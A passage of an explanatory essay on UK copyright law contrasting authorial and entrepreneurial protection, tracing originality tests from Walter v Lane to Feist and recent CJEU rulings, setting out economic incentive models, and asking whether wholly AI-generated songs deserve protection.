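# Authorial and entrepreneurial protection in copyright: the incentive case for each, and content made without human creativity

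## Two kinds of protection within copyright

Copyright is a property right in books, songs, pictures, films, recordings and similar material. Its owner can stop other people from using the work in certain ways, or let them do so in return for payment. The first copyright statute, the Statute of Anne of 1710, gave authors control over who could reproduce their books, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

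The United Kingdom's copyright law is now in the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Under section 16, other people need the owner's permission to copy a work, issue copies to the public, rent or lend it, perform, show or play it in public, communicate it to the public electronically (such as by broadcasting it or putting it online) or adapt it. Some of these rights cover only some kinds of work; the adaptation right, for instance, covers only literary, dramatic and musical works. A person can infringe by using only a "substantial part" of a work. Copyright arises automatically if the work qualifies, without registration.

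Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the underlying facts and ideas. Parliament has also made exceptions for purposes such as quotation, criticism and news reporting, and copyright eventually expires. Material that no exclusive right covers is in the public domain, and anyone may use it. A novel enters the public domain when its copyright expires, but the facts in a new biography are there from the day of publication, as is anything that never met the conditions for protection.

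### Costly to make, cheap to copy

The usual economic argument for such a right is that, without it, copying can prevent producers from recovering their costs. Suppose a band and its record company spend £20,000 making an album that 10,000 people will buy, and each download costs them almost nothing to supply. They need about £2 a copy to break even. A rival who copies the finished album has spent none of the £20,000 and can sell it at 10p for a profit. If the buyers go to the rival, the record company loses the money it spent, and a company that expects this may decide not to make the album.

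Economists call the recorded music in this example a public good, which means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else (a thousand people can listen to the same song without wearing it out) and that it is hard to keep out people who have not paid. A market tends to supply too little of such a good, because the people who bear the cost cannot collect from the people who benefit. Copyright addresses this by giving the owner a legal means of keeping non-payers out. But if a copy is priced at £2, a listener who would have paid 50p goes without, even though 50p is far more than the copy costs to supply.

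The UK Government puts the argument more briefly, describing copyright as a remedy for "market failure" in the production of creative output. Some of the £20,000 in the example covered the songwriters' living costs while they wrote, and the rest paid for studio time, engineers and getting the album to listeners. British copyright law has separate rights for these two kinds of investment.

### One song, several copyrights

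Section 1 of the 1988 Act lists eight kinds of work: literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, sound recordings, films, broadcasts, and the typographical arrangement of published editions, meaning the layout of the printed page. The list is closed, with no residual category for things that fit nowhere else, as the copyright scholar Paul Torremans explains in *The Role of the CJEU’s autonomous concepts as a harmonising element*.

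The word "original" applies only to the first four kinds, which lawyers call authorial works. To qualify, such a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, a test with a long and disputed history. The other four are entrepreneurial works. Copyright in them goes to the producer, broadcaster or publisher as a reward for investment and doesn't require creativity.

A recorded song contains both kinds. The words are a literary work and the tune is a musical work, so both are authorial. The sound recording is entrepreneurial. CopyrightUser's *The Eight Categories*, a teaching resource on UK law, adds that a musical arrangement may also carry a copyright, and that each of these rights may have a different author or owner. Initially, the lyricist owns the rights in the words, the composer owns those in the tune, and the producer owns those in the recording. Part I of the Act defines the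 producer as whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the making of the sound recording", which will often be a record company rather than the person at the mixing desk.

The singer is not on this list because copyright does not cover a voice. Singers have separate performers' rights over recordings of their performances, though the government has heard anecdotally that they often transfer these rights to the producer.

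Because the rights are separate, the permissions needed depend on the use. A second band that records its own version of the song copies the words and the tune, so it needs a licence from whoever owns those. It does not need one from the record company, because it makes new sounds instead of copying the recording. A film-maker who wants the original track on a soundtrack needs permission for the words, the tune and the recording.

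The copyrights also end at different times. Suppose a composer and a lyricist write a song together in 2026 and a record company releases it the same year. The composer dies in 2060 and the lyricist in 2070. Because they wrote the words and music to be used together, both copyrights last for 70 years after the later death, until the end of 2140. The recording's copyright ends 44 years earlier, at the end of 2096. With old music, the recording's copyright outlasts the composition's. Beethoven's symphonies are in the public domain, but a recording of one that an orchestra releases in 2026 is under copyright. Any other orchestra can still record the same symphony.

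### The recording of birdsong

Both kinds of protection apply to the song, but the recording's copyright does not depend on the music in it. As the UK Government points out, the law protects a recording of birdsong in similar terms to a recording of music.

The birdsong recording contains no lyrics, and no musical work either, since no person composed anything. It also has no performer in the legal sense, because performers' rights attach to live performances by individuals. Copyright still protects the recording itself. The definition in section 5A of the 1988 Act covers recordings of literary, dramatic or musical works, but it also separately covers "a recording of sounds, from which the sounds may be reproduced", which includes birdsong.

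The section's one restriction is that no copyright arises in a recording to the extent that it copies an earlier recording, so a person who transfers an old tape to a new disc gets no new right. The Act has a matching rule for typographical arrangements that reproduce those of a previous edition. This is a very low bar, because a recording must be new but need not be difficult or expensive to make, or of good quality.

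The recordist's right is correspondingly narrow and covers only those recorded sounds. A neighbour can record the same blackbird from the same hedge the next morning and sell the recording.

### The two kinds compared

The table follows the 1988 Act as amended. The 50-year term for broadcasts comes from *Copyright law the basics*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Most of the other terms run from the end of the calendar year in which the relevant event happens.

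| | Authorial works | Entrepreneurial works |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for protection | Originality | No originality; recordings and page layouts must not be copies of earlier ones |
| First owner | The author, or the employer if an employee made the work in the course of employment | Recording: the producer. Film: the producer and principal director. Broadcast: the person making it. Page layout: the publisher |
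| What counts as copying | Reproducing the work in any material form, including electronic storage | Taking the recorded sounds or images themselves, even by photographing a film frame. Page layout: making a facsimile |
| Length of protection | The author's life plus 70 years | Recording: 50 years from making, or 70 from release if that comes within the 50. Film: usually 70 years from the last death among its main creators. Broadcast: 50 years. Page layout: 25 years from publication |
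| Moral rights | The author can claim credit and object to derogatory treatment | None for producers, broadcasters or publishers; a film's director has both |

Moral rights, in the last row, are personal to the creator. An author can waive them but not sell them, and keeps them even after transferring the copyright to a publisher. Parliament did not give moral rights to record companies, for which a right to protect one's honour as an artist would make little sense.

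Films have features of both kinds of protection. The Act lists them beside recordings and demands no originality, yet the principal director shares first ownership with the producer. The usual term depends on when the director, the writers of the screenplay and dialogue, and the composer of any specially written music die. A film can also qualify for both kinds of protection at once. CopyrightUser describes *Norowzian v. Arks* (1999), in which a director had made *Joy*, a short film of a dancer, using jump cuts that gave the dancer movements no body could perform. An advertising agency then made a Guinness advert influenced by it. The agency had used no footage from *Joy*, so the director had no claim over the film as a film. He argued instead that *Joy* was also a dramatic work, and the Court of Appeal agreed that a film could be one. He still lost, because the agency had borrowed a style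 and a technique, which copyright does not protect. The authorial right could have covered an imitation shot from scratch if the advert had taken enough of what the director created, but the entrepreneurial right could not.

Judges rely on the distinction too. In 2016 the High Court heard a claim by Sky and the England and Wales Cricket Board over an app on which users shared clips of cricket broadcasts, and had to decide how much of a broadcast or film is a substantial part when there is no originality to measure. The law firm EIP's *Sharing of video clips infringed Sky and ECB copyright* (2016) records that Mr Justice Arnold related these "entrepreneurial rights" to the investment of the broadcaster or film producer. He held that the court should look at the degree of reproduction, in both quantity and quality. The report in PLC Magazine's *IP and IT law bytes* (2016) calls them "signal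 rights", a name that fits because the owner has a right in the transmission or the footage, whatever it shows.

### One word or two

British lawyers call both kinds of protection copyright, but most of continental Europe does not. As Mondaq's *Comparative Guide* notes, countries with an authors' right tradition reserve that right for original works and protect recordings and broadcasts through neighbouring rights, which EU law calls related rights. The EU requires its member states to provide copyright for original works and related rights in sound recordings, the first fixation of films, and broadcasts. The UK Government treats these two categories as corresponding to the authorial and entrepreneurial parts of its own law.

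The difference is partly one of labels, but it causes confusion. "Copyright requires a human author" is a fair summary of the position in the EU, where "copyright" refers to authors' rights. It is wrong about British law, under which a recording of birdsong has copyright even though the bird is not an author.

Giving the investment rights a separate label has not settled whether they are a good idea. In *Neighbouring Rights are Obsolete* (2019), the Dutch scholar Bernt Hugenholtz attacks these rights in recordings, broadcasts and films as outdated and "inherently unbalanced" because they have no threshold test. A producer gets the right without having to show a substantial investment. That complaint was already serious when making a record meant hiring a studio.

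### When nobody is the author

With content from AI systems, as with birdsong, one kind of protection can apply without the other. People often confuse two sorts of such content. An AI-assisted work is made with an AI tool, but its creative expression comes from a person. The UK Government gives the examples of a photographer who takes an original picture and edits it with an AI tool, and a writer who gets editing help from an AI assistant. These are authorial works like any others. Content is wholly AI-generated when no person determined its expression through creative choices. For example, someone asks a music generator for a cheerful song about rain and a minute later has words, a tune and a vocal track.

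The line between them can fall within a single song. If a person writes the lyrics and a system supplies the melody and the voice, the lyrics have an author and the melody appears to have none. Courts in different countries have begun to differ on how much a person must contribute and whether detailed prompting is enough.

The words and tune of the song about rain have no claim to authorial protection, except under a special British rule for computer-generated works, which the government proposes to abolish. The recording may still be protected by the entrepreneurial right. In the government's view, that right will apply to AI-generated music and film just as it applies to recorded birdsong, even if the special rule is abolished.

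That position is in some tension with the core rationale for copyright given in the same government report, which is to encourage and reward human creativity. That rationale is a good reason to leave the words and the tune in the public domain, but it gives no reason to protect the recording. Any case for protecting the recording has to rest on the investment, and it is an open question whether investment alone can justify an exclusive right in a work that no one created.

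British law has long protected recordings of birdsong. But the recordist had to buy equipment and wait for the birds, and a rival who copied the recording would have avoided that expense and effort. A person who types a request for a song about rain spends very little, and a rival could type another request. The government doubts that any market failure exists for wholly AI-generated creative output, because the marginal cost of production is very low. It raised that doubt about the special rule for computer-generated works, but the reasoning applies equally to a recording that cost a few pence to make.

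## What the law counts as an author's original creation

To be protected by copyright, the words and tune of a song must be original, but a recording of birdsong need not be. An original work must not be copied from another, though it does not have to be new or surprising. A painter who copied no one else's picture owns the copyright in her view of Venice even if it looks much like a thousand others. For most of the twentieth century, British courts accepted a work as original if its author had put enough independent skill or labour into it. Courts in the United States, the EU and Britain now look for creativity instead, so a telephone directory that passed the old test can fail the new ones.

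### Lord Rosebery's speeches

The British test grew out of a dispute about newspaper reports. Reporters for The Times had taken down speeches by Lord Rosebery, a former prime minister, and in 1899 the publisher John Lane published a book of the speeches, almost word for word as they had appeared in the paper. The newspaper's owners sued, but Rosebery took no part in the case. The Literary Copyright Act of 1842 protected "books", so the question in *Walter v Lane* was whether a reporter who wrote down another man's words could be the author of a book. CIPIL, the University of Cambridge's centre for intellectual property law, records that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by four to one in 1900 that he could.

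The majority treated the speech and the report as two different things. Rosebery was the author of the speech, but The Times had paid for the report and its reporter had worked to produce it. Lord Davey objected to Lane's profiting from that "skill, labour, and expense", and The Spectator (1900) quoted him with approval. The Lord Chancellor compared the reporter to a man who collects the name, address and occupation of everyone on a street and publishes them in a book. The law gave that man a copyright, and the Lord Chancellor saw no reason to deny one to the reporter. Other newspapers lost nothing by this, since each could send its own reporter to hear Rosebery and own the resulting report.

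Lord Robertson dissented. He said that the reporter had added nothing of his own to the speech, and that one might as well claim copyright in a speech after transcribing it from a phonograph. The Spectator accepted the comparison but argued that phonographs cost money too, and that whoever pays to turn a speech into a printed page has a moral right to stop others from appropriating it. This is a reasonable argument for protecting investment, but it has nothing to do with authorship. A modern court could protect the phonograph's owner through the separate right in sound recordings. That right did not exist in 1900, so judges who thought The Times deserved protection had to treat its reporter as an author.

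Parliament added the word "original" in the Copyright Act 1911, and Mr Justice Peterson interpreted it in *University of London Press Ltd v University Tutorial Press Ltd* (1916), a dispute over mathematics examination papers. The defendants argued that the examiners had drawn on knowledge common to all mathematicians and had spent little time on the questions. Peterson found neither point relevant. He held that a work need not contain original ideas or express them in a novel way, but it must "originate from the author" and not be a copy. The papers met this test because the examiners had thought out the questions themselves.

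He added a "rough practical test", that what is worth copying is prima facie worth protecting. CIPIL calls this one of the most problematic maxims in British copyright law. People rarely sue over a work that nobody has copied, so a court that relied on the maxim would find for almost every claimant. A work is also often worth copying just because of the money that went into it.

Lawyers after 1911 took *Walter v Lane* to have set the level of originality, and the Court of Appeal still assumed in 2005 that it was good law. The resulting skill-and-labour test protected both creativity and labour. An examiner who devised a new problem got the long authorial copyright for creating something. A man who spent a month copying names off doorbells got the same copyright for his labour, though he had created nothing, as did a firm that paid ten employees to copy the names for it.

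### The Kansas telephone directory

American judges had the same difficulty, and some of them openly granted copyright for the "sweat of the brow". The US Supreme Court ended that practice in 1991. Rural Telephone Service Company provided telephone service to several communities in northwest Kansas. Feist Publications wanted to include Rural's subscriber listings in a directory covering 11 telephone areas. When Rural refused to license the listings, Feist took them anyway, altering many but leaving several unchanged. Two lower courts found for Rural, holding that copyright protects telephone directories, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

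The Court held that originality is a constitutional requirement, because the US Constitution lets Congress give exclusive rights to "authors" in their writings. Originality means independent creation plus a "modicum of creativity". Nobody is the author of a fact, because a person who finds out a subscriber's number has not created it. Someone who gathers facts may still be the author of the collection if the choice of what to include or how to arrange it shows some creativity. The copyright then covers only the selection and arrangement, so anyone may use the facts.

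Rural's white pages lacked even a modicum of creativity. The company listed every subscriber's name, town and telephone number. The US Supreme Court said this selection "could not be more obvious", and arranging the listings alphabetically was an age-old practice. Rural had a valid copyright in the directory as a whole because of some introductory text and some original material in the yellow pages, but that copyright did not cover the listings.

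*Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc* (O'Connor, 1991) was an easy case on incentives, whatever one thinks of the Court's reasoning. O'Connor notes that a state regulation required Rural to issue an updated directory every year as a condition of its monopoly, so it would have printed the white pages with or without copyright. A firm that can choose whether to spend money on collecting data has different incentives.

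### Useful, laborious and uncreative

Jane Ginsburg, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in favor of such firms while *Feist* was still before the Court. Her *Creation and Commercial Value* (1991) concerns directories, maps, databases and other works of "low authorship", her term for works that took effort but show little of anyone's personality.

Ginsburg argued partly from history. The first US copyright statute, of 1790, covered maps, charts and books, and people value a chart of an unknown coast for its accuracy. American judges and writers of the time looked mainly at the labour that went into a work. The idea that a work must reflect its author's individuality appeared around the mid-nineteenth century, and Ginsburg thought it supplemented the older view without replacing it.

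Her economic argument is harder to dismiss. People buy a directory for the information in it. If copyright covers only the arrangement, a rival can copy all the entries and rearrange them, and the firm that paid to collect them loses its reason to do so. Courts that wanted to protect such works often claimed to find something personal in the arrangement, a claim she considered contrived.

Ginsburg argued that people who object that nobody should own facts are confusing whether a work has copyright with how far the copyright reaches. Even if copying a directory wholesale is banned, anyone can still collect the same names independently. Early American courts had worked roughly on that basis. A rival mapmaker could publish a competing map after doing his own survey, and in an 1847 case about two dictionaries of flowers, a Massachusetts court asked whether the second compiler had added enough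 "new toil and talent". She thought that some modern courts had gone too far by forbidding rivals even to rework the data into a different product. For that kind of use she proposed a compulsory licence, under which the second compiler would have to pay a fee but would not need permission, much as US law lets any band record its own version of a song once the composer has licensed a first recording.

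She also considered the objection that computers were removing the labour from compiling. She answered that it applies only to works that really took no labour, and that compilations are useful to society however they are made. From an incentive standpoint, the second point seems weaker to me than the first, because people need no encouragement to make a useful list that takes no effort or money.

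The Supreme Court's decision came out as Ginsburg's chapter was going to press, and she added a postscript. The Court could have said only that the current statute did not protect facts, but it also relied on the Constitution, which prevented Congress from amending the statute to protect uncreative compilations. Ginsburg took this as a sign that the Court wanted to settle the matter in favour of wide public access to information. The decision left her asking whether a telephone directory would become original if it also listed subscribers' eye colour and, if so, whether a rival could copy the eye colours, since they are facts too. A compiler who aims to include everything makes no selection, so the most complete directory may have the weakest claim to copyright.

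None of this refutes her economic point. The Court decided that authors' copyright cannot be the remedy, but left open whether compilers' investment should earn them some other right, such as the database right the EU created a few years later.

### Free and creative choices

The EU reached a similar position more slowly. It requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation, a phrase the Court of Justice (CJEU) has been explaining since 2009. That year the Court ruled on a dispute between the Danish newspapers' association and Infopaq, a company that scanned newspaper articles for its clients and printed out extracts of 11 words. According to IPPT's summary of the ruling, *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), the Court held that even 11 words can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation. The Danish Supreme Court later held that such extracts can be protected works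 and that Infopaq needed consent, which ended what Wolters Kluwer's *Denmark* describes as an eight-year dispute. Lord Davey's reasoning would have let the newspapers rely on what the articles cost them, but under *Infopaq* they had to rely on how their journalists had put words together.

Two later rulings clarified the test. In *Painer* (2011), the Court held that a portrait photographer can make free and creative choices, for example about pose, lighting and framing, that give the picture a personal touch, so even a simple portrait may be original. *Football Dataco* (2012), the nearest European equivalent of *Feist*, concerned football fixture lists. Drawing up a season's fixtures takes considerable labour and skill, but the Court held that these do not justify copyright in a database unless they express originality in the selection or arrangement of its contents. It also held that there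 is no originality where rules or other constraints leave no room for creative freedom.

A Swedish maker of dining tables and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system each accused a retailer of selling copies, and courts in Stockholm and Germany asked the CJEU when a useful object counts as a work. In December 2025, the Court ruled in *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) that furniture must meet the same test as anything else, and it explained the test.

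The designer must have had room to choose, which is missing where technical needs dictate the design, and must have used that room creatively. The choices must give the object a unique appearance that reflects its author's personality. A carpenter who makes a table 74 centimetres high instead of 75 has chosen freely, but nobody would recognise the carpenter in the result. The choices must also be visible in the object, so an intention that does not show in the table does not count. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati (2025) stresses in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* that courts may not presume creativity and that whoever sues must prove it.

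A striking appearance does not by itself make an object original. A design made of familiar shapes can be original if the designer arranges them creatively. A court may consider whether museums have exhibited the piece or whether another designer might have arrived at something similar, but neither is decisive.

Long before these rulings, in the same volume as Ginsburg's chapter, Hugenholtz had attacked the idea that one can measure an author's freedom. Following the Swedish scholar Stig Strömholm, he argued that courts decide on policy grounds what ought to be protected, then describe the author's choices as free or dictated to fit that decision. On his account, judges will find the format of a business directory unoriginal if they think a monopoly in such directories would be harmful, and creative if they think it would be useful. The duty to identify particular creative choices makes this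 harder to hide, but "the imprint of the author's personality" still leaves judges a lot of latitude. Within three weeks of the furniture ruling, a court in Düsseldorf held that the body of the Fender Stratocaster, an electric guitar from 1954, was a protected work. According to Mondaq, this was a default judgment against a Chinese seller, so the court heard no argument about which of the guitar's curves were there for the player's comfort.

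### A British court changes the test

British courts still follow the Court of Justice's rulings up to the end of 2020, and these have displaced the skill-and-labour test. *THJ v Sheridan*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2023, concerned a program for options traders that displays live market data as tables and graphs. Its developer, Andrew Mitchell, had fallen out with a business partner, who went on using images of the charts in his teaching. The trial judge still applied the old test, finding the charts original because Mitchell had put sufficient skill and labour into them.

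Lord Justice Arnold (2023), in *THJ v Sheridan*, held that this was the wrong test and that the European one is more demanding. The IPKat (2023), an intellectual property blog, quotes an earlier judgment to the same effect, that EU law had "raised rather than lowered the hurdle".

The charts also met the higher standard. Arnold considered only their appearance, not what the program did. Mitchell had taken the components from a software library, and opposing counsel compared his work to building with Lego bricks. Arnold agreed with the comparison, but arranging the parts can itself be creative. The limited evidence all favoured Mitchell. He had decided where each component went and picked the fonts and colours. Nobody had put it to him in court that technical requirements left him no choice, and the defendants had not produced any similar displays by other developers.

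That evidence probably would not satisfy the 2025 ruling, which does not bind British courts. Mitchell had not explained his choices, because nobody asked him to, and a court might struggle to identify a personal imprint in the fonts and the order of the buttons. Similarly, CIPIL thinks the reasoning in *Walter v Lane* is unlikely to survive *Infopaq*, but asks whether a reporter might make creative choices when deciding on the punctuation and whether to mention the audience's reaction.

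The British and European courts also differ on how far protection reaches. Arnold found little creativity in the charts, so he held that only a close copy would infringe. The Court of Justice says that the degree of originality is irrelevant to infringement, and asks whether the copy reproduces creative elements of the work in a recognisable manner. In practice the difference may be small, since a work with few creative elements contains little protected material to copy. But "recognisable" is vague. Rosati points out that the Court did not say who must recognise the elements, and an interior designer will notice things in a table that most people miss. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art* makes the more basic objection that the Court borrowed the recognisability test from a case about sound recordings, which need no originality to be protected.

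### Two lists of restaurants

Suppose a compiler spends a year walking every street of a city and publishes an alphabetical list of all 500 restaurants, with addresses and telephone numbers. A food critic spends an afternoon choosing the 20 where she would take a visiting friend. Neither writes any reviews. A rival publisher wants to use both lists.

Under the skill-and-labour test, both lists are original. The compiler is in the same position as the Lord Chancellor's man in the street. The critic worked quickly, but so did the London examiners, and she thought out the list herself. A rival may walk the streets and make his own list of 500, but he may not use the compiler's list to save himself the walk. Ginsburg quotes Lord Eldon, who likewise held in 1809 that a second mapmaker cannot copy the first map to spare himself the "labor and expense" of a survey.

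*Feist* reverses the compiler's position. She included every restaurant and gave the obvious details in the obvious order, so nothing in the list is creative and the rival may reprint it whole. The critic's selection is very probably original. In 1984 a US appeals court protected a price guide to some 18,000 baseball cards because its compilers had used their judgment to pick out 5,000 as premium, and choosing 20 restaurants out of 500 takes the same sort of judgment. The rival may take any address from the critic's list, and probably two or three of her restaurants for a list of his own, but he may not publish her 20 as a set.

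Courts in the EU and Britain would probably reach the same results today, though the critic would have to show that she chose the restaurants using her own judgment. If she had listed the 20 cheapest restaurants, or the 20 nearest the station, price or distance would have determined the selection.

| Test | All 500, in alphabetical order | Personal choice of 20 | What a rival may copy |
|---|---|---|---|
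| Skill and labour | Original, because of the year's work | Original, because she thought it out herself | Neither list, but he may collect the same facts himself |
| *Feist* | Not original | Very probably original | All of the 500; the facts about the 20, but not the selection |
| Author's own intellectual creation | Not original | Original if the choices are creative and personal | The same as under *Feist*, unless the database right covers the 500 |

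The compiler could try to improve her position by grouping the 500 restaurants by the kind of evening they suit. That arrangement might well be original, but the rival could put the names back into alphabetical order and sell the list, which was Ginsburg's worry. The critic, meanwhile, gets as long a copyright for an afternoon's work as a novelist gets for a book.

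## The case for rewarding creation

The argument from the album example, that free copying discourages people from making new works, applies to novelists as much as to bands. Economists have worked it out in some detail. It is a decent argument for some kind of copyright, but a much weaker one for requiring works to be creative.

### A novel that costs £24,000

The best-known version of the argument is in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (1989), by the economist William Landes and the federal judge Richard Posner. They divide the cost of a book into two parts. The first, the cost of expression, is the cost of creating the book. It consists mainly of the author's time and what the publisher spends on finding, editing and typesetting the manuscript, and it is the same whether the book sells ten copies or a million. The second is the cost of printing, binding and distributing the book,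 which rises with every copy. For simplicity, Landes and Posner treat author and publisher as one person.

An author has to write a book before anyone knows how well it will sell. In the model, people create a work only if they expect the revenue from copies, minus the cost of making them, to at least equal the cost of expression.

Suppose that writing and editing a novel costs £24,000, and that each copy costs £2 to make and sells for £10, leaving a margin of £8. A publisher with the exclusive right to the novel sells 4,000 copies and earns a total margin of £32,000. That covers the £24,000 and leaves £8,000, so the book is worth making.

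Suppose there is no copyright, and rivals publish their own editions once the publisher has sold 1,000 copies. The rivals have no manuscript to pay for, so they can sell at just over £2, and the publisher has to match them. It has earned £8,000 on the first 1,000 copies and will earn almost nothing on the rest, so it loses about £16,000. A publisher that expects this loss will turn the novel down.

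Uncertainty makes the problem worse. If the novel has an even chance of selling 4,000 copies or none, the expected margin is £16,000, and a success would have to earn £48,000 to make publishing it worth the risk. Publishers therefore need large profits on their hits to pay for their failures. But rivals can wait to see which novels succeed and reprint only those, and the more a hit earns, the more rivals gain by copying it.

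### What readers and later writers lose

As with the album, some people don't buy the novel at full price. Suppose another 4,000 readers would pay between £2 and £10 for it, spread evenly over that range. A copy costs £2 to make, so on average each of them misses out on £4 of benefit, or £16,000 between them. Whether copyright causes this loss depends on what the novelist would have done without it. If she would not have written the book, there would have been no cheap copies either, and these readers have lost nothing. If she would have written it anyway, perhaps to make her name as a lecturer, they have lost £16,000 to an incentive she did not need. Landes and Posner regard this balance between access and incentives, usually called the incentive-access trade-off, as the central problem in copyright law.

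Stronger protection also harms writers, because nearly all of them borrow. Suppose the first author to write about young lovers whose parents are feuding owned that plot. Every later author would have to think of a different one, disguise the borrowing or buy a licence. If the licence cost £10,000, the next novelist's cost of expression would rise from £24,000 to £34,000, more than the £32,000 that 4,000 copies bring in. She would drop the book, even though no rival could lawfully have copied it. Beyond some point, stronger protection therefore reduces the number of new works.

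This is Landes and Posner's main reason for thinking that copyright should cover an author's expression but not her ideas. They also expect that a right in ideas would start a rush to claim them, since a plot takes little time to think up and could earn fees from everyone who later used it in their own work. Authors might choose limited rights if they had to decide before knowing whether they would borrow more than others borrowed from them. The first authors would have less reason to agree, because they had nobody to borrow from.

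### The model in symbols

Landes and Posner set out the model again in a 2003 book. Valkonen and White summarise and criticise it in *An Economic Model for the Incentive/Access Paradigm of Copyright Propertization*. The model's central variable, z, is the level of protection. When z is 0 there is no copyright, and when z is 1 the right never expires, has no exceptions and is perfectly enforceable.

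| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Price of a copy | £10 |
| c | Author's cost of making one more copy | £2 |
| x | Number of copies the author sells | 4,000 with exclusivity |
| z | Level of protection, from 0 to 1 | |
| e(z) | Cost of expression, which rises with z | £24,000, or £34,000 for the novelist who needs a licence |

The author creates the work if

(p − c)x ≥ e(z)

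Raising z, the level of protection, increases both the author's revenue and the cost of expression, e(z). It limits copying by others, so the author can sell more or charge more, but it also leaves authors less material to borrow freely. More protection therefore brings more works when z is low, because the gain in revenue exceeds the added cost, and fewer when z is already high, because the added cost is larger. If e(z) is close to zero, as it is for much of what AI systems generate, the work may be worth making without any protection.

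The aim is not simply to get as many works as possible. In simplified form, the benefit to society is

W(z) = N(z) × w(z) − A(z)

Here N is the number of works, w is the average benefit of a work to its readers and author after subtracting the cost of creating it, and A is the cost of running the copyright system. The best level of protection, z*, is the one that maximizes W. It will usually be lower than the level that produces the most works, because weakening protection slightly from that level would barely reduce the number of works and would make the rest cheaper to read.

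In practice z covers the length, breadth and enforcement cost of copyright, and Valkonen and White point out that each has its own best level. A country could therefore get the exceptions about right and still let copyright last far too long.

Valkonen and White also question the model's assumption that the author can make every copy at the same cost, while copiers' costs rise as they supply more. The mathematics depends on this assumption, which lets the author sell at a profit even when some copying is lawful. Landes and Posner defended it as realistic because some copying is easy, such as taping a television programme at home, and some is not. Valkonen and White reply that stronger protection mainly raises a copier's fixed cost, since he has to write new material or buy a licence, and that one more digital copy costs almost nothing whoever makes it. Their objection weakens the equations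 more than the conclusion, because their own model, which does not depend on counting copies, also has a best level of protection somewhere between none and complete.

### Breyer's doubts

Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a US Supreme Court justice, doubted that the book trade needed copyright as much as people assumed. In *The Uneasy Case for Copyright* (1970), he examined how abolishing it would affect particular kinds of book. He expected lower prices, wider distribution and less time and money spent getting permission.

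Breyer also argued that fewer books might not be a loss. A professor who gave up writing textbooks might teach more, or write research papers instead. Breyer thought nobody could predict whether the marginal writer would do more good or less in another occupation. Abramowicz notes in *A New Uneasy Case for Copyright* that later scholars largely ignored this part of Breyer's article. Breyer cautiously concluded that "we should hesitate to abolish copyright protection".

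Barry Tyerman published a reply the next year, and Landes and Posner took up the argument in 1989. They accept that authors have other ways of earning a return. The original publisher has a head start, and copies may be worse than the original, as with paintings. A publisher can make buyers promise not to copy, or charge more for the first copies because people will copy from them. Professors who publish can earn higher salaries as well as royalties.

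But technology had shortened the head start and improved the copies. Contracts work only when there are few buyers, and charging more for the first copies fails once people can make copies of copies. They also expect that, without copyright, publishers would hide their publication dates and favour fads that sell out before anyone can copy them. They concede that it may be hard to tell whether copyright is good on balance.

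Abramowicz offers a stronger argument for Breyer's point about the marginal writer. Suppose 3,500 of the novel's 4,000 buyers would otherwise have bought a similar novel and enjoyed it nearly as much. The publisher still earns its £32,000 and goes ahead, but most of that money would have gone to other publishers, and society has spent £24,000 on a small increase in choice. So there can be too many novels as well as too few. Abramowicz does not think this justifies radical change, because the overall balance is so uncertain. More competition between similar books may also lower their prices.

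### Why the work has to be creative

The model explains why the originality rule excludes copies. A copier avoids the cost of expression, whereas someone who independently writes the same thing pays it in full. The model does not explain why the work must also be creative. Suppose the compiler who walked the streets to list 500 restaurants spent £24,000 doing so and sells her list at £10 a copy. The figures are the same as for the novel, so a rival who reprints the list after she has sold 1,000 copies leaves her with the same £16,000 loss.

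Lichtman (2001), in *Copyright as a Rule of Evidence*, rejects the usual explanations for copyright's creativity requirement, including the claim that uncreative works have little value. Guides to used-car prices and registers of bone marrow donors are uncreative but valuable, and a telephone directory that listed people by height would be more creative but less useful than an ordinary one. Even if uncreative works were worthless, the law would have little need to screen them out, because the owner of a work that nobody wants earns nothing from it.

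Another explanation is that uncreative works are cheap and would appear anyway. Some are cheap, but a large database can be very expensive, and many creative works, such as a photograph taken in a second, cost almost nothing. Lichtman also doubts that a right in directories would distract authors from literature, since a novelist like Mark Twain would not have compiled telephone books instead. A publisher might move some money from novels to directories, but investors might also move money from novels to restaurants, and nobody wants to make restaurants less profitable to get better books.

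In his own explanation, the creativity requirement keeps out of court the cases in which similarity is not good evidence of copying. If four people each compile a directory of Asian restaurants in Chicago, the results will look much alike whether or not anyone copied, and a court will struggle to tell copying from independent work. If two novels share a whole page of text, there is little doubt that copying took place.

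This is the best of the explanations, but it supports a narrower rule than the one courts apply. Compilers can plant false entries to catch copiers, as Rural, the Kansas telephone company in *Feist*, had done. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, four of the listings Feist reprinted were fictitious, so Rural had clear proof of copying, but it still lost. Lichtman accepts the narrower rule and argues that courts are wrong to refuse protection when there is no real problem of proof.

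Abramowicz suggests a different reason for allowing copying. If rivals will enter the directory business anyway, it is wasteful to make each of them collect the same information. But if rivals can copy, the first compiler may decide not to produce a directory at all. Abramowicz acknowledges this danger and treats *Feist* as a close case.

Landes and Posner considered a much stricter standard, which would protect works only to the extent that they are new, as patent law does for inventions. They objected that originality is even more debatable in fiction than in technology, so authors and publishers would not know whether they owned anything until they went to court. But some legal scholars favour a higher standard because they think that requiring more creativity for a copyright would make authors more creative.

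### Lottery tickets for creativity

Buccafusco, Burns and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Tests of Intellectual Property Laws’ Creativity Thresholds*, tested that theory on people recruited online. They paid each participant $1, offered a chance at a $500 prize, and randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of rules. In the "no incentive" group, performance did not affect the chance of winning. In the "copyright" group, every point scored earned a lottery ticket, so even a weak answer had some chance. In the three "patent" groups, only people who scored in the top 50%, 25% or 5%, depending on the group, got tickets, again one per point.

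| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Load a wagon with the most valuable goods under a weight limit, in three minutes | The patent groups packed more valuable loads than the copyright group, which did about as well as the no-incentive group |
| List words and phrases that play on "key", such as "monkey" | The top-25% group gave significantly more creative answers than the copyright group; the overall pattern also favoured the patent groups |
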